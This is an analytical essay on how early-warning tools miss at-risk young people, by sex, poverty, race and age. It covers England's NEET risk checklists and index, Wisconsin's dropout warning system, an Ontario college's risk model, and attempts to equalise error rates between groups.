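School tools predict what later happens to a young person, such as becoming NEET (not in education, employment or training) in England or failing to finish high school on time in Wisconsin, whereas social care models learn mainly from agencies' decisions. An auditor who can follow pupils after they leave school can therefore count missed cases without relying on a caseworker's judgement. English councils rarely manage to follow them, and nobody appears to have published missed cases by sex, free school meals or area for any of the English tools.

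### The checklists

English councils have a legal duty to help young people stay in education or training until they are 18. Many use a checklist called Risk of NEET Indicators (RONI) to decide whom to support. *NEET Risk Index* (Addario, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes Blackpool Council's version, which has 15 indicators, including attendance below 85%, exclusion from school, special educational needs, a child protection plan and contact with the youth offending team. One to three indicators mean low risk, four to six medium and seven or more high. Caseworkers offer support to pupils in the high band.

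Blackpool's checklist counts every indicator equally, so it rates a pupil in council care with no other indicator "low risk". In Addario and colleagues' study of a million young people, 52% of those who had been in care later spent at least a year not in education, employment or training, although many of them would have had other indicators too. Blackpool can't work out how many such low-rated pupils its checklist misses, because it can't trace what most pupils did after 16. Schools supply the data for only 70–90% of pupils, and staff sometimes fill in the indicators from memory.

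IFF Research studied seven unnamed councils and carried out 27 interviews with council, school and careers staff for the Youth Futures Foundation's *Research into the use and effectiveness of Risk of NEET Indicators (RONIs)*, published in 2026. All seven councils use eligibility for free school meals, which go to children from low-income families, as a risk indicator. Two found that broad indicators like this one flagged too many pupils who were not at risk, and now ask schools to name the pupils who need help. Another lowered the weight on free school meals because so many local pupils were eligible.

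Recent changes also removed gender and ethnicity, which councils had not seen affect the results. Neighbourhood deprivation is not among the common indicators, though one council's earlier tool used it. Councils adapt their tools to their area in other ways, such as by giving more weight to special educational needs or adding refugee status.

These adjustments respond mainly to false alarms, which staff notice when they meet a flagged pupil who is doing fine. Staff are much less likely to notice when an unflagged pupil becomes NEET two years later. Some staff worry about an "invisible middle" of pupils who need support but meet few of the indicators. None of the seven councils had formally evaluated its tool, and following young people becomes harder once they turn 18. One council wanted to count missed cases by checking the scores that the previous year's NEET young people had received,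 but it lacked the staff.

### The NEET Risk Index

The National Centre for Social Research built its index to weight indicators instead of counting them equally. Addario and colleagues linked the school records of 1,090,555 state school pupils in England, who finished compulsory schooling in 2011 and 2012, to later records of study, work and benefits. The outcome was at least 12 consecutive months not in education, employment or training (NEET) between the ages of 16 and 24, which 134,147 pupils (12%) experienced.

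The team fitted a separate logistic regression for each school year from Year 6 (age 10 to 11) to Year 11 (age 15 to 16). A pupil's index is the sum of the weights that apply, plus a small adjustment for the council area, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In the Year 11 model, three or more years of free school meals add 0.80, and ever having lived in an area among the most deprived fifth by IDACI adds 0.37. The team did not include sex as a predictor.

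The weights convert into a probability if one starts from the model's base value of −3.40. Take a pupil in an average council area who passed no GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and was persistently absent in Year 11:

- The four weights that apply (no passes at all, no pass in English, none in maths, and absence) are 1.68 + 0.31 + 0.41 + 0.60 = 3.00. The total is −0.40, a probability of 40%.
- With three years of free school meals as well, the total is 0.40, or 60%.
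- With a deprived neighbourhood on top, it is 0.77, or 68%.

A cut-off of 50% would flag the two poorer pupils but not the better-off pupil with the same school record. At that cut-off, 89% of the Year 11 model's predictions were correct, but it flagged 33,213 of the 134,147 young people who became NEET, a false negative rate (FNR) of 75%.

Addario and colleagues advise against a strict cut-off and offer three bands instead. The high band holds 2% of pupils, 71% of whom became NEET. The medium band holds 22% of pupils, 28% of whom became NEET. A council that supported only the high band would miss nearly nine in ten of the young people who became NEET. A council that supported both bands would miss about a third of them, but would have to work with almost a quarter of all pupils.

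The index gives some reason to worry about councils that reduce the weight on free school meals. After accounting for exam results, absence and special needs, pupils with three or more years of free school meals still had 2.2 times the odds of becoming NEET. But free school meals alone are a poor basis for a list, because about half of those who became NEET had never received them in Years 6 to 11. About 55% of those who became NEET had never lived in one of the most deprived areas.

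In the index's area figures, "lowest IDACI quintile" means the most deprived fifth, as Youth Futures Foundation's *NEET Prevention through Early Risk Identification* confirms. However, an appendix to the methods report prints the NEET rates for deprived and other areas the wrong way round for Years 6 to 10. The printed rates would imply that about a fifth of all pupils became NEET, when the true figure is 12%.

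Earlier predictions are less accurate. The AUC passes 0.80 only in Year 10 and reaches 0.83 in Year 11, once exam results are in. Frontline staff in Blackpool thought 16 was too late to do much. The team has not tested the index on later pupils. Only 7% of the pupils it studied were persistently absent in Year 11, compared with 27% of Year 11 pupils in 2024/25, so the absence weight would now apply to about four times as large a share of pupils. If today's absentees are a less unusual group than those of 2011, that weight will produce more false alarms.

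### Why the same weights could miss more young men

In *Risk factors for becoming NEET* (2026), the Department for Education compared NEET rates between groups. It used survey answers and school records for 4,417 young people who were 13 or 14 in 2013. The share who spent six months or more NEET at ages 17 to 19 was 6 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 8 points higher for those who had been eligible for free school meals than for the rest.

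The analysts used Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition to split each gap into two parts. The first is the part that would close if both groups had the same risk factors. The second comes from factors that affect one group more strongly, or from causes missing from the data. Differences in risk factors accounted for the gap between pupils eligible for free school meals and other pupils, but these differences accounted for little or none of the gap between men and women. For example, 54% of pupils eligible for free school meals had low GCSE results, compared with 26% of other pupils.

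In a tool that relies on school records, free school meals partly stand in for risk factors that the records don't contain, such as parents' qualifications and whether the pupil took part in leisure activities. The government's model included those factors, so the free school meals result does not mean that a council can safely drop the indicator.

For young men, the problem is that nothing in the school record stands in for whatever raises their risk. Suppose 1,000 young women and 1,000 young men have identical risk factors, so a score with the same weights for both flags 200 of each. Among the women, 21% of those flagged and 6% of the rest become NEET, making 90 in all. The men's rate is six points higher, so 150 of them become NEET. How many men the score misses depends on who carries the extra risk:

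| Group | Flagged and became NEET | Missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42 | 48 | 0.53 |
| Men, if each man's risk is 6 points higher | 54 | 96 | 0.64 |
| Men, if each man's risk is two-thirds higher | 70 | 80 | 0.53 |
| Men, if only the flagged men are at higher risk | 102 | 48 | 0.32 |

If men's extra risk comes from something outside the records that affects all men alike, the score misses twice as many men as women and has a higher FNR for men. If the risk factors affect men in proportion, the FNRs are equal but the score still misses 32 more men than women. The score misses no more men than women only if the extra risk falls entirely on men who already score highly. The government analysis can't show which of these cases holds, so it is a reason to measure the FNR by sex but doesn't provide an estimate.

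Addario and colleagues tested sex and ethnicity as extra inputs. They left them out because the index was meant to cover things that services can act on, and because adding them barely changed the AUC. The small change in AUC is weak evidence of equal treatment, since the AUC can stay almost the same while misses shift from one sex to the other. In the index's own data, 13% of women and 12% of men became NEET, the opposite of the government's finding. The two studies used different cohorts and definitions, so if the index misses one sex more often, it could be either one. Addario and colleagues have the records to settle this, and would only need to split their table of correct and incorrect predictions by sex, free school meals and area.

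### A model against a checklist

*Predicting Students at Risk of Becoming NEET*, an undated University of Warwick student project by Mulgund, Humphries and colleagues, directly compares a checklist with a model. Working with a council and a youth charity, the team trained gradient boosted trees on the council's records. The model found 111 of the 167 students who became NEET, an FNR of 34%, and wrongly flagged 387 others, so about one flag in five was right.

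The model produced 51% fewer false alarms than the council's checklist when both missed the same number of cases. When both flagged the same number of students, the model found 20 more of the 167 cases, which would lower the miss rate by 12 percentage points. Weighting the indicators therefore seems to help, at least in this council.

The most important input was a caseworker's rating of how much support the student needed, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge staff already had. Free school meals were a poor predictor, as they were for some of the councils IFF Research studied. The caseworker's rating may already reflect a family's poverty, which would leave little for the indicator to add. The project does not report results by group. It found that students whose destination the council did not know resembled those who became NEET and outnumbered them by more than two to one.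 If many of these students were NEET, the true number of missed cases is higher than 56.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin has much better evidence, because the state could see who graduated. Its Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). DEWS estimated each middle school student's probability of finishing high school within four years. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, absences, suspensions, race, gender, family income and school characteristics.

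Students who scored within about three points of 78.5% were labelled moderate risk. Those below that range were labelled high risk, and those above it low risk. The state advised schools to look first at high-risk students, and counsellors mainly used the labels to sort new ninth-graders, who are about 14.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system on about 215,000 students whom it had scored in eighth grade and whose graduation results were known. The AUC was 0.80. The last column below converts their figures into students per 1,000:

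| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time, per 1,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | 10 |
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% | 25 |

About 68 students in every 1,000 did not graduate on time. A school that helped only high-risk students would miss 35 of them, a false negative rate (FNR) of about 51%. A school that also helped moderate-risk students would miss 25, or about 37%. Students with too little data had no score, and the state told schools not to assume that they were safe.

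About seven in ten of Wisconsin's high-risk labels were false alarms. This was partly deliberate. A reporter told PBS Wisconsin that the state had designed the system to accept more false alarms. Students in the moderate band, around the cut-off, had a 17% chance of not graduating on time. Flagging students at that level of risk amounts to treating a missed student as about five times as bad as a false alarm.

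Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the labels improved graduation rates. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just below a cut-off with those just above it. These students are almost identical, so any difference in their graduation rates should come from the label. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6. For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

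The data are consistent with either no effect or a substantial one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that the state gave schools no firm instructions on what to do with a score and kept no systematic record of the help students received. So even correctly flagged students may have received no help.

### False alarms by race, and students ranked too low

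The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) summarises the news site's April 2023 investigation into the system. It reports that the state's own 2021 analysis found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. (Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* gives the same figures but credits them to the Berkeley researchers.) The department replied that the analysis was not racist but reflected a racist education system.

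Perdomo and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, that the system could prioritise white students over equally at-risk students from other groups. Among students who graduated 80% of the time, white students scored around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.60. Both scores count as high risk, but a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first. In the same way, the system put students with disabilities and those eligible for free or reduced-price lunch behind equally at-risk classmates. The researchers also plotted the curves for boys and girls, but discuss no gap between them.

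The two findings are compatible if the false alarm rate is the share of on-time graduates who had been flagged. It can hardly be the share of flags that proved wrong, because non-white students were less likely to graduate than white students with the same score, so flags on them were right more often. In 2019–20, about 25% of Black students did not graduate on time, compared with 6% of white students. A far larger share of Black students therefore had low scores, including many who went on to graduate, even though the scores overstated white students' risk more.

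On that reading, the system flagged at least 42% of the Black students who graduated on time. Unless it ranked Black students worse than chance, it flagged an even larger share of the Black students who did not graduate on time. It therefore probably missed a smaller share of Black students in need than of white students in need, and harmed Black students mainly through false alarms. The Markup's reporting suggested that the labels might lower teachers' opinion of students. Neither study published false negative rates by group.

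A policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, also raised a legal objection, telling The Markup (2023) that a government's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts in a letter that it wanted to explore data tools that met schools' current needs. In August 2026, its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page still described the system's future as under evaluation. The state's graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, its highest since the current measure began, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Those students were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running, so the rate is not evidence that schools do better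 without it.

### Predicting from the school instead of the student

In a paper published at a fairness conference in June 2025, Perdomo and colleagues asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They predicted graduation from the characteristics of schools and districts alone, such as size, budget and the make-up of the student body. Adding each student's test scores, absences and disciplinary record improved the predictions only slightly. Within a given school environment, these individual features were only weakly related to graduation. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

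Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by school and district would raise graduation at least as much as the individual scores did, would cost less and would be easier to explain. This argument depends on help working equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If help works best for students with particular problems, such as long absences, choosing by school would reach many students who gain little from it. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different geography, such as New York City.

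This approach works badly for a poor student in a well-off school. Suppose a district has 1,000 places on a support programme and two high schools with 1,000 students each. At the poorer school, 250 students will not graduate on time, 200 of them from low-income families. At the well-off school, 40 will not, including 12 of its 100 low-income students. All the places go to the poorer school, so those 12 students do not get one.

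The programme misses 40 of 290 students in need, an FNR of 14%, which is far lower than DEWS achieved with its labels. It misses 12 of the 212 low-income students in need (6%) and 28 of the 78 others (36%), so an auditor comparing students by family income would conclude that it favours poor students. But the 12 it misses are all the low-income students in need at the well-off school. An auditor would find this only by comparing low-income students across schools. Using area indices in place of family income creates a related problem.

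An individual score might also miss these students. Their average risk is 12%, about half that of the typical student at the poorer school, so a single list based on family income and school would still rank them lower. Only something in their own records, such as absences, could move them up, and in Wisconsin such records added little to the predictions. The district could instead reserve a few places at each school for students whom staff nominate, as English schools add names to a council's list.

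England's councils could not copy the Wisconsin approach by ranking whole council areas, because differences between areas accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in who became NEET, and for 1.4–1.7% once Addario and colleagues allowed for pupils' characteristics. Individual schools might differ more, but the team dropped them from the model, partly because school names were hidden in the data and partly because a school's effect can fade within a few years. The index therefore depends mostly on the pupil's own record. A pupil with three years of free school meals gets 0.80 towards the score in a well-off neighbourhood and 1.17 in a deprived one, so the pupil in the well-off neighbourhood still gets about two-thirds of the weight that the index gives to poverty.

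## An Ontario college's early warning system

Neither of the Wisconsin studies published false negative rates by group, but an audit of a Canadian college's model did, though it gave them a misleading name. Centennial College, one of Ontario's 24 publicly funded colleges, scores students on their chance of finishing their programme, and its advisers use the scores to decide whom to contact. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, posted in April 2026, McConvey, Das and colleagues rebuilt the model from the college's records and compared its errors by gender, age and residency. They found that the model misses struggling women more often than struggling men, and struggling older students far more often than younger ones.

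### What the advisers see

The college began using its Early Alert System in the 2022–23 academic year. McConvey and Guha (2024), in *This is not a data problem*, interviewed 33 people there, from students to vice-presidents, in the summer of 2023. McConvey was a full-time employee of the college at the time. Advisers see a red, yellow or green label for each student in their care, but not the probability behind it, and students don't know that the labels exist.

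A commercial platform, DataRobot, cleaned the data and chose the algorithms automatically. The data scientist who built the models could see little of how they worked and would say only that their accuracy was "more than half". The data team had no procedure for checking bias, but a director on the advising side trusted the team to be doing it. For new students, the strongest predictor was a combination of age, programme and application season, which surprised the advisers.

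### The rebuilt model

McConvey and colleagues had 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019, 61,375 for domestic students and 40,978 for international students. They used only what the college knows when a student enrols. Following the college's design, they trained separate models for domestic and international students, because domestic students' admissions records have high-school grades and international students' have English test scores. Both models use gradient boosting, with age and gender among the 45 inputs. The researchers split the records by date and ran the fairness tests on 15,461 students.

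Each model estimates the probability that a student will succeed, meaning complete the programme within the allowed time. In the training data, 85% of international students and 67% of domestic students succeeded, so predicting success for everyone would have been correct for the same percentages. The international model classified 91% of students correctly and the domestic model 82%. The international model's higher accuracy mostly reflects how few international students fail to finish in time.

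The system then ranks students by their estimated probability of success and labels the bottom 23% high risk, the next 27% medium risk and the top half low risk.

### Which error is the missed case

The audit's main table lists a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR) for each group without defining "positive". The term could mean either success or failure, because the text describes the system as predicting who will be unsuccessful and the models as producing probabilities of success. The numbers show which meaning applies.

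For women who are domestic students, the false positive rate is 0.32, the false negative rate is 0.10 and the success rate is 73%.

- If "positive" means success, the model wrongly predicts failure for 10% of the 730 (73 women) and wrongly predicts success for 32% of the 270 (86 women). That makes 159 mistakes, an accuracy of 0.84.
- If "positive" means failure, the model misses 10% of the 270 (27 women) and wrongly flags 32% of the 730 (234 women). That makes 261 mistakes, an accuracy of 0.74.

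The published accuracy is 0.84. The published F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the positive class, is 0.89. This matches the first reading, while the second would give 0.65. The first reading also fits the other three combinations of gender and residency.

The published FPR is therefore the share of unsuccessful students whom the model missed. McConvey and three colleagues use the same convention in *Fairness Theatre*. The 0.61 for domestic students aged 36 to 40 means that the model missed 61% of the unsuccessful students in that group. A reader who took it for a false alarm rate would wrongly conclude that the model had flagged 61% of the group's successful students.

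### Women and men

With the columns renamed, the gender results are:

| Group | Unsuccessful students missed (published as FPR) | Successful students flagged (published as FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic women | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Domestic men | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| International women | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| International men | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In both populations, the models miss a larger share of the women who don't succeed than of the men, so a woman heading for failure is less likely to get a call from an adviser. The models also raise more false alarms about men. Among domestic students, the model still misses slightly more men than women, about 94 compared with 86 out of 1,000 students of each sex, because 41% of men and 27% of women did not succeed.

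### Age, and which figures concern young people

Only the first three rows of the next table cover people aged 25 or under. The last two columns are estimates because the audit doesn't give success rates for each age group. These rates can be calculated from its error rates and F1 scores, and the results match the published gaps between age groups in predicted success to within a percentage point.

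| Age | Domestic: share missed | International: share missed | Domestic students who did not succeed | Missed per 1,000 domestic students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or under | 0.21 | 0.19 | about 39% | about 80 |
| 19 to 20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | about 44% | about 90 |
| 21 to 25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | about 33% | about 95 |
| 26 to 30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | about 25% | about 85 |
| 31 to 35 | 0.41 | 0.29 | about 19% | about 80 |
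| 36 to 40 | 0.61 | 0.70 | about 17% | about 100 |
| 41 to 50 | 0.53 | 0.69 | about 21% | about 110 |

The most striking figures, from 0.53 to 0.70, are all for students over 35. Among young people, the model missed between 18% and 29% of those who did not succeed. The only visible difference between the younger age groups is in the domestic model, which missed 29% of unsuccessful students aged 21 to 25 and about 20% of those who were younger. The audit gives no group sizes or margins of error by age, so it is hard to judge how reliable that difference is.

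The domestic model's miss rate rises steeply with age, although the last column shows that it misses roughly one in ten of all students at every age. Older students fail less often, so the same number of misses is a much larger share of those who needed help.

Lower base rates probably don't explain all of the age gap. If the scores of successful and unsuccessful students follow bell curves of equal width, the published errors imply an AUC of about 0.88 for domestic students aged 19 to 20 and 0.79 for those aged 36 to 40. The same calculation gives about 0.89 for domestic women and 0.88 for domestic men. The model therefore seems to distinguish successful from unsuccessful students about equally well among women and men, but less well among older students than younger ones.

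The audit doesn't break down its gender figures by age. In a larger set of the college's records, which *Fairness Theatre* uses, 69% of new students were under 25. The rates for women and men therefore describe mostly young people, but the large minority of older adults could account for part of the gap if more of them were women.

### How the tiers change the picture

Advisers see the risk tiers, not the yes-or-no predictions behind these error rates, and the tiers use different cut-offs. The high-risk tier includes students whose estimated chance of success is below about 0.39, and the medium tier includes those between about 0.39 and 0.80.

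At the usual cut-off of 50%, the model predicts failure for a student with an estimated 45% chance of success. If that student is unsuccessful, the prediction counts as a caught case. But the student is not in the bottom 23%, so the label is "medium". Using the high-risk tier instead of the prediction therefore adds missed cases in every group that has unsuccessful students between the two cut-offs.

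Among students who did not succeed, the system placed 74% of the men and 63% of the women in the high-risk tier, so it missed 26% of the men and 37% of the women. These figures appear to combine domestic and international students, since the reported *p*-value fits a test on about 4,000 unsuccessful students, roughly the total for both populations. To make the figures comparable, the first column below averages the two populations' miss rates, assuming equal numbers of men and women.

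| Unsuccessful students missed | Prediction at a 50% cut-off | High-risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about 31% | 37% |
| Men | about 22% | 26% |
| Gap | about 9 points | 11 points |

The tiers raise the miss rate for both sexes and widen the gap slightly. Most of the gap is present before the tiers are applied, and McConvey and colleagues' own measure of the gender gap in high-risk labels grows only from 36% to 40%. These figures don't support their argument that the gap comes from the decision to use three fixed tiers and not from the model's errors.

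Different base rates would be enough to produce this gap. Suppose that about 32% of men and 21% of women do not succeed, the averages for the two populations, and that the scores are accurate and rank both sexes equally well. If the ranking is just good enough for the bottom 23% to contain 70% of all unsuccessful students, as it did in the audit, that tier misses 26% of unsuccessful men and 37% of unsuccessful women. These match the rates in the audit, so the audit's rates are not evidence that the model is biased against women.

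The audit also gives the chance of a high-risk label as 94% for students aged 25 or under and 75% for those over 35. These can't be the shares of unsuccessful students who were labelled high-risk, because that tier caught only about 70% of unsuccessful students overall and most students are young. The percentages therefore can't be turned into miss rates, though the difference between the age groups is in the same direction as in the age table.

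### A quota as a rule about who gets help

A ranking only puts students in order. Under the quota, a student just inside the bottom 23% gets the most intensive help and the next student does not. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows formally that when a public body serves people in order until its budget runs out, the chance of a place is 1 for everyone above the cutoff and 0 for everyone below it. Each person who joins the queue above the cutoff pushes somebody else below it.

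A student's label therefore depends on the other students. Someone with a 38% chance of success is high risk at Centennial, but would be medium risk in a year with many weaker applicants.

The size of the high-risk tier also doesn't depend on how many students need help. About 26% of the test students did not succeed, so even a perfect ranking would have missed about one in ten of them if the tier held 23% of students. If 35% did not succeed in a bad year, a perfect ranking would miss a third of them. If only 15% did not succeed, a third of the high-risk labels would be false alarms.

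Smaller quotas also widen the relative gap between groups. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) derive the approximate law *D* ∝ exp(*t* × *ρ* × *Δ*), where *D* is how many times more likely one group is to get a place than the other, *t* is the cut-off, *ρ* is how closely the score tracks real risk, and *Δ* is the difference in average risk between the groups. Fewer places mean a higher cut-off, so *D* grows.

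In a test on 583 families known to Toronto's Children's Aid Society, a language model scored case notes for lack of progress towards the families' goals. The average score was 0.443 for families in the inner city and 0.385 for the rest. As the number of hypothetical places fell, the relative gap between the two areas widened, though the estimates fluctuated a good deal because few families were left at the top of the list.

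Their ratio counts everyone in a group, whether or not they need help. The same pattern appears among students who do need it if the Centennial calculation above is repeated with smaller quotas:

| Places for | Unsuccessful men reached | Unsuccessful women reached | Men's chance relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% of students | 74% | 63% | 1.2 times |
| 10% of students | 40% | 29% | 1.4 times |
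| 5% of students | 22% | 14% | 1.5 times |

The law also implies that a more accurate score widens the gap, because random error occasionally gives people in the lower-risk group a place. That is a poor reason to prefer an inaccurate model here, since a more accurate ranking would reach more of the unsuccessful students of both sexes.

McConvey and colleagues suggest replacing the percentile tiers with fixed probability thresholds. For the students in the audit, a threshold of 0.39 would produce the same high-risk list as the 23% quota, and so the same gender gap. Fixed thresholds would help in other years, when the list could grow or shrink with need, if the college could pay for a longer one. A college could also reserve places for particular groups, as Moon and Guha's second scheme does. In their example, there was housing for 5% of the shelter residents waiting for it. Refugees were 26%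 more likely than others to get a place under strict ranking and 13% more likely under reserved shares. *Fairness Theatre* tested six ways of adjusting a model's output on the college's records in September 2026.

### Two claims about the tiers that need correcting

The audit's summary describes international students as disproportionately flagged. Among unsuccessful students, they were 1.12 times as likely as domestic students to get a high-risk label, so the tier missed them less often. Among all students, they were probably flagged much less often than domestic students, at about 15% against 28% if the quota applied to a single list of both populations. A single list fits the audit's results better than separate quotas, which would have put about 1,440 international students in the high-risk tier. Only about 940 international students in total did not succeed, so at most 65% of those labels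 could have been right, whereas the audit reports that 72% to 82% were right for those under 31.

McConvey and colleagues also call the medium tier poorly calibrated, because its Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0.04 for the low-risk tier. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. It is bound to be high for students whose outcome is uncertain. Even an exactly correct probability of 60% has an average Brier score of 0.24. The medium tier covers estimated risks of failure from 20% to 61%, and accurate probabilities spread evenly over that range would give about 0.23, so 0.18 is no sign of error. The researchers are still right that students across this wide range get the same label, and that advisers are likely to read "medium" as a moderate need for help.

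### What the records can't settle

The researchers audited a replica, so the live system may make different mistakes. DataRobot chose the live algorithms, and the college updates its scores each semester with grades and other new information, which should make later labels more accurate than the ones at enrolment. The replica in *Fairness Theatre* was built on 168,550 of the college's records from 2008 to 2023. Before calibration, it missed 48% of unsuccessful women and 32% of unsuccessful men, and 34% of unsuccessful students under 25 and 62% of those over 35. After the researchers calibrated its scores, the figures for women and men rose to 56% and 41%. Both replicas miss women and older students more often, so that pattern looks sound, but the size of the miss rates depends heavily on how the researchers built the model.

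The label is a larger problem because it counts students who transferred to another institution as unsuccessful, along with those who failed or dropped out. Suppose that 50 of the 270 unsuccessful women in every 1,000 had moved to a university, and that the model had predicted success for 40 of them because of their good school records. Without those 50, the model would have missed 46 of 220 women, or 21%, which is slightly below the published rate for domestic men. Nobody can check this without separate records of transfers. The college also ran support programmes during those years, so some students may have finished because of that help.

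The audit has no data on race or disability and reports no error rates by any measure of deprivation. The nearest substitutes for deprivation were the student's funding source and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college, both of which the two models used as inputs. According to *Fairness Theatre*, the team didn't compare groups on either one because the college had first-generation status for only 47% of students and the funding categories showed little beyond residency. The dataset also contains partial postal codes, which researchers could match to neighbourhood income.

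Centennial College (2025) announced that it had suspended 54 programmes that year, citing financial pressure from federal policy on international students. The replica models relied heavily on programme features such as length and credential type, so error rates from the 2011–2019 records may not apply well to today's students.

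## What happens when missed cases are evened out between groups

When an audit finds that a tool misses more women than men, or more toddlers than teenagers, developers can adjust it until the rates match. Lima Neto and colleagues tried this in Leicestershire with two standard methods, and *Fairness Theatre* tested six others on the Ontario college's records. Most of these corrections changed very little or narrowed a gap by missing more people in need. The few that reached more people in need did so mainly by flagging more people overall.

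### A separate cut-off for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed correcting a model's decisions after training and leaving the model itself alone. The corrected decision depends only on a child's score and group, and sometimes on a lottery. Lima Neto and colleagues call this method the threshold optimiser. To even out missed cases, it takes these steps:

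1. Using past records, calculate each group's false negative rate (FNR) at every possible cut-off.
2. Choose a target FNR and find the cut-off in each group that produces it. If no cut-off produces it exactly, flag some of the children at the boundary by lottery.
3. Repeat this for every possible target and keep the one with the best overall result, which usually means the fewest mistakes.

The last step matters most, because many targets would make the groups equal. Hardt and colleagues point out that a tool that flagged everybody or nobody would have equal error rates across groups.

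The earlier example has 1,000 older children, half with a 60% risk and half with a 20% risk, and 1,000 younger children, 200 with a 60% risk and 800 with a 20% risk. The table compares the single 50% cut-off with three ways of making the two groups' rates of missed cases equal.

| Rule | Older children missed (of 400) | Younger children missed (of 280) | False alarms | Children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
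| One cut-off | 100 (25%) | 160 (57%) | 280 | 700 |
| Equal FNR, fewest mistakes | 229 (57%) | 160 (57%) | 194 | 486 |
| Equal FNR, same number of places | 187 (47%) | 131 (47%) | 338 | 700 |
| Equal FNR, a miss counts as three mistakes | 100 (25%) | 70 (25%) | 640 | 1,150 |

An optimiser that counts every mistake equally will take 214 older children off the list, 129 of whom need help, and add no younger children. This adds only 43 mistakes overall, because each removal has a 40% chance of avoiding a false alarm. Bringing the younger children's missed-case rate down to 25% would instead mean flagging 450 more of them, each with a 20% risk, and would add 270 mistakes. If a missed case counts as three mistakes, flagging the younger children adds less to the total than removing the older ones. Whether the correction removes older children or adds younger ones therefore depends on how bad the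 developers consider a missed case to be.

### Retraining with changing weights

Exponentiated gradient reduction changes the model itself. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes cost more than others:

1. Train the model with every mistake costing the same.
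2. Compare each group's FNR with the overall rate.
3. Raise the cost of missing a child in groups with a high FNR, and lower it in groups with a low FNR.
4. Retrain the model with the new costs, and repeat until the gaps fall within a limit that the developer has set.
5. Keep the models from all the rounds and choose between them by a weighted lottery whenever a new child needs a decision.

For example, if the model misses far more toddlers than teenagers, the next round of training might give a missed toddler a weight of 1.4 and a missed teenager a weight of 0.6. This puts more emphasis on finding toddlers in need, but less on finding teenagers.

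The lottery in the last step means that two children with identical records can get different results. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of such methods, describes the resulting model as the randomised classifier with the fewest errors that still meets the fairness limit. Missed children and false alarms again count equally as errors, unless the developer specifies otherwise.

### The Leicestershire results

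Lima Neto and colleagues applied both methods to all three models, correcting for different characteristics each time:

| Model | Corrected for | Threshold optimiser | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some action | Age and attendance | Smaller gaps, FNR up by more than 0.30 in every group | Smallest gaps, FNR down in most groups, overall 0.21 to 0.15 |
| Early Help support | Gender and IDACI | Smaller gaps, overall FNR up | Smaller gaps, overall FNR up |
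| No action | Age | Smaller gaps, FNR up in every group | Smaller gaps, FNR up in every group |

The threshold optimiser raised the some-action model's false negative rate (FNR) by more than 0.30 in every group. The test set had about 2,440 children who had received some action. The original model missed about 510 of them, and the corrected model must have missed at least 730 more. Among children under 7.5, whose FNR was already 0.38, the corrected model must have missed more than two-thirds.

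The team may have optimised for something other than the fewest mistakes, such as making the two error rates equally low. Since 57% of the children had received some action, minimising mistakes would have produced a longer list of flagged children. The paper's "optimal" point on the model's ROC curve, which gives equal weight to both error rates, has an FNR of 0.47.

The gradient method gave the only good result, and most of the improvement came from a longer list. Recall, the base rate and precision give the share of children flagged:

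- before correction, 0.80 × 0.57 / 0.61 ≈ 74%
- after correction, 0.85 × 0.57 / 0.59 ≈ 82%

In a group of 1,000 children, the correction would add about 73 to the list, of whom about 28 had received some action. Adding 73 unflagged children at random would have found about 32 such children, so a lower cut-off for everyone would probably have reduced the overall FNR by at least as much. The correction mainly shifted misses between age groups. The FNR fell in most groups but not all, and the group most likely to have done worse is teenagers, of whom the original model missed only 3%.

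The two methods probably raised misses on the support model because they reversed the team's decision to lower its cut-off to 0.25. Only 33% of children have the outcome, so a method that counts all mistakes equally would flag fewer children than that cut-off does. The some-action model already used a cut-off of 0.5, so the gradient method had no lowered cut-off to reverse.

The team's test had also found no significant bias by gender or IDACI in the support model, so the correction increased the number of missed children to close gaps that could have been due to chance. The paper's discussion says the corrections improved this model, which contradicts its results.

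The no-action model predicts a good outcome, so the rise in its FNR might be an improvement. If the corrected model marked fewer children as needing nothing, it probably also wrongly marked fewer children who did need help. The paper gives no figure for these errors.

### Why accurate scores and equal errors conflict

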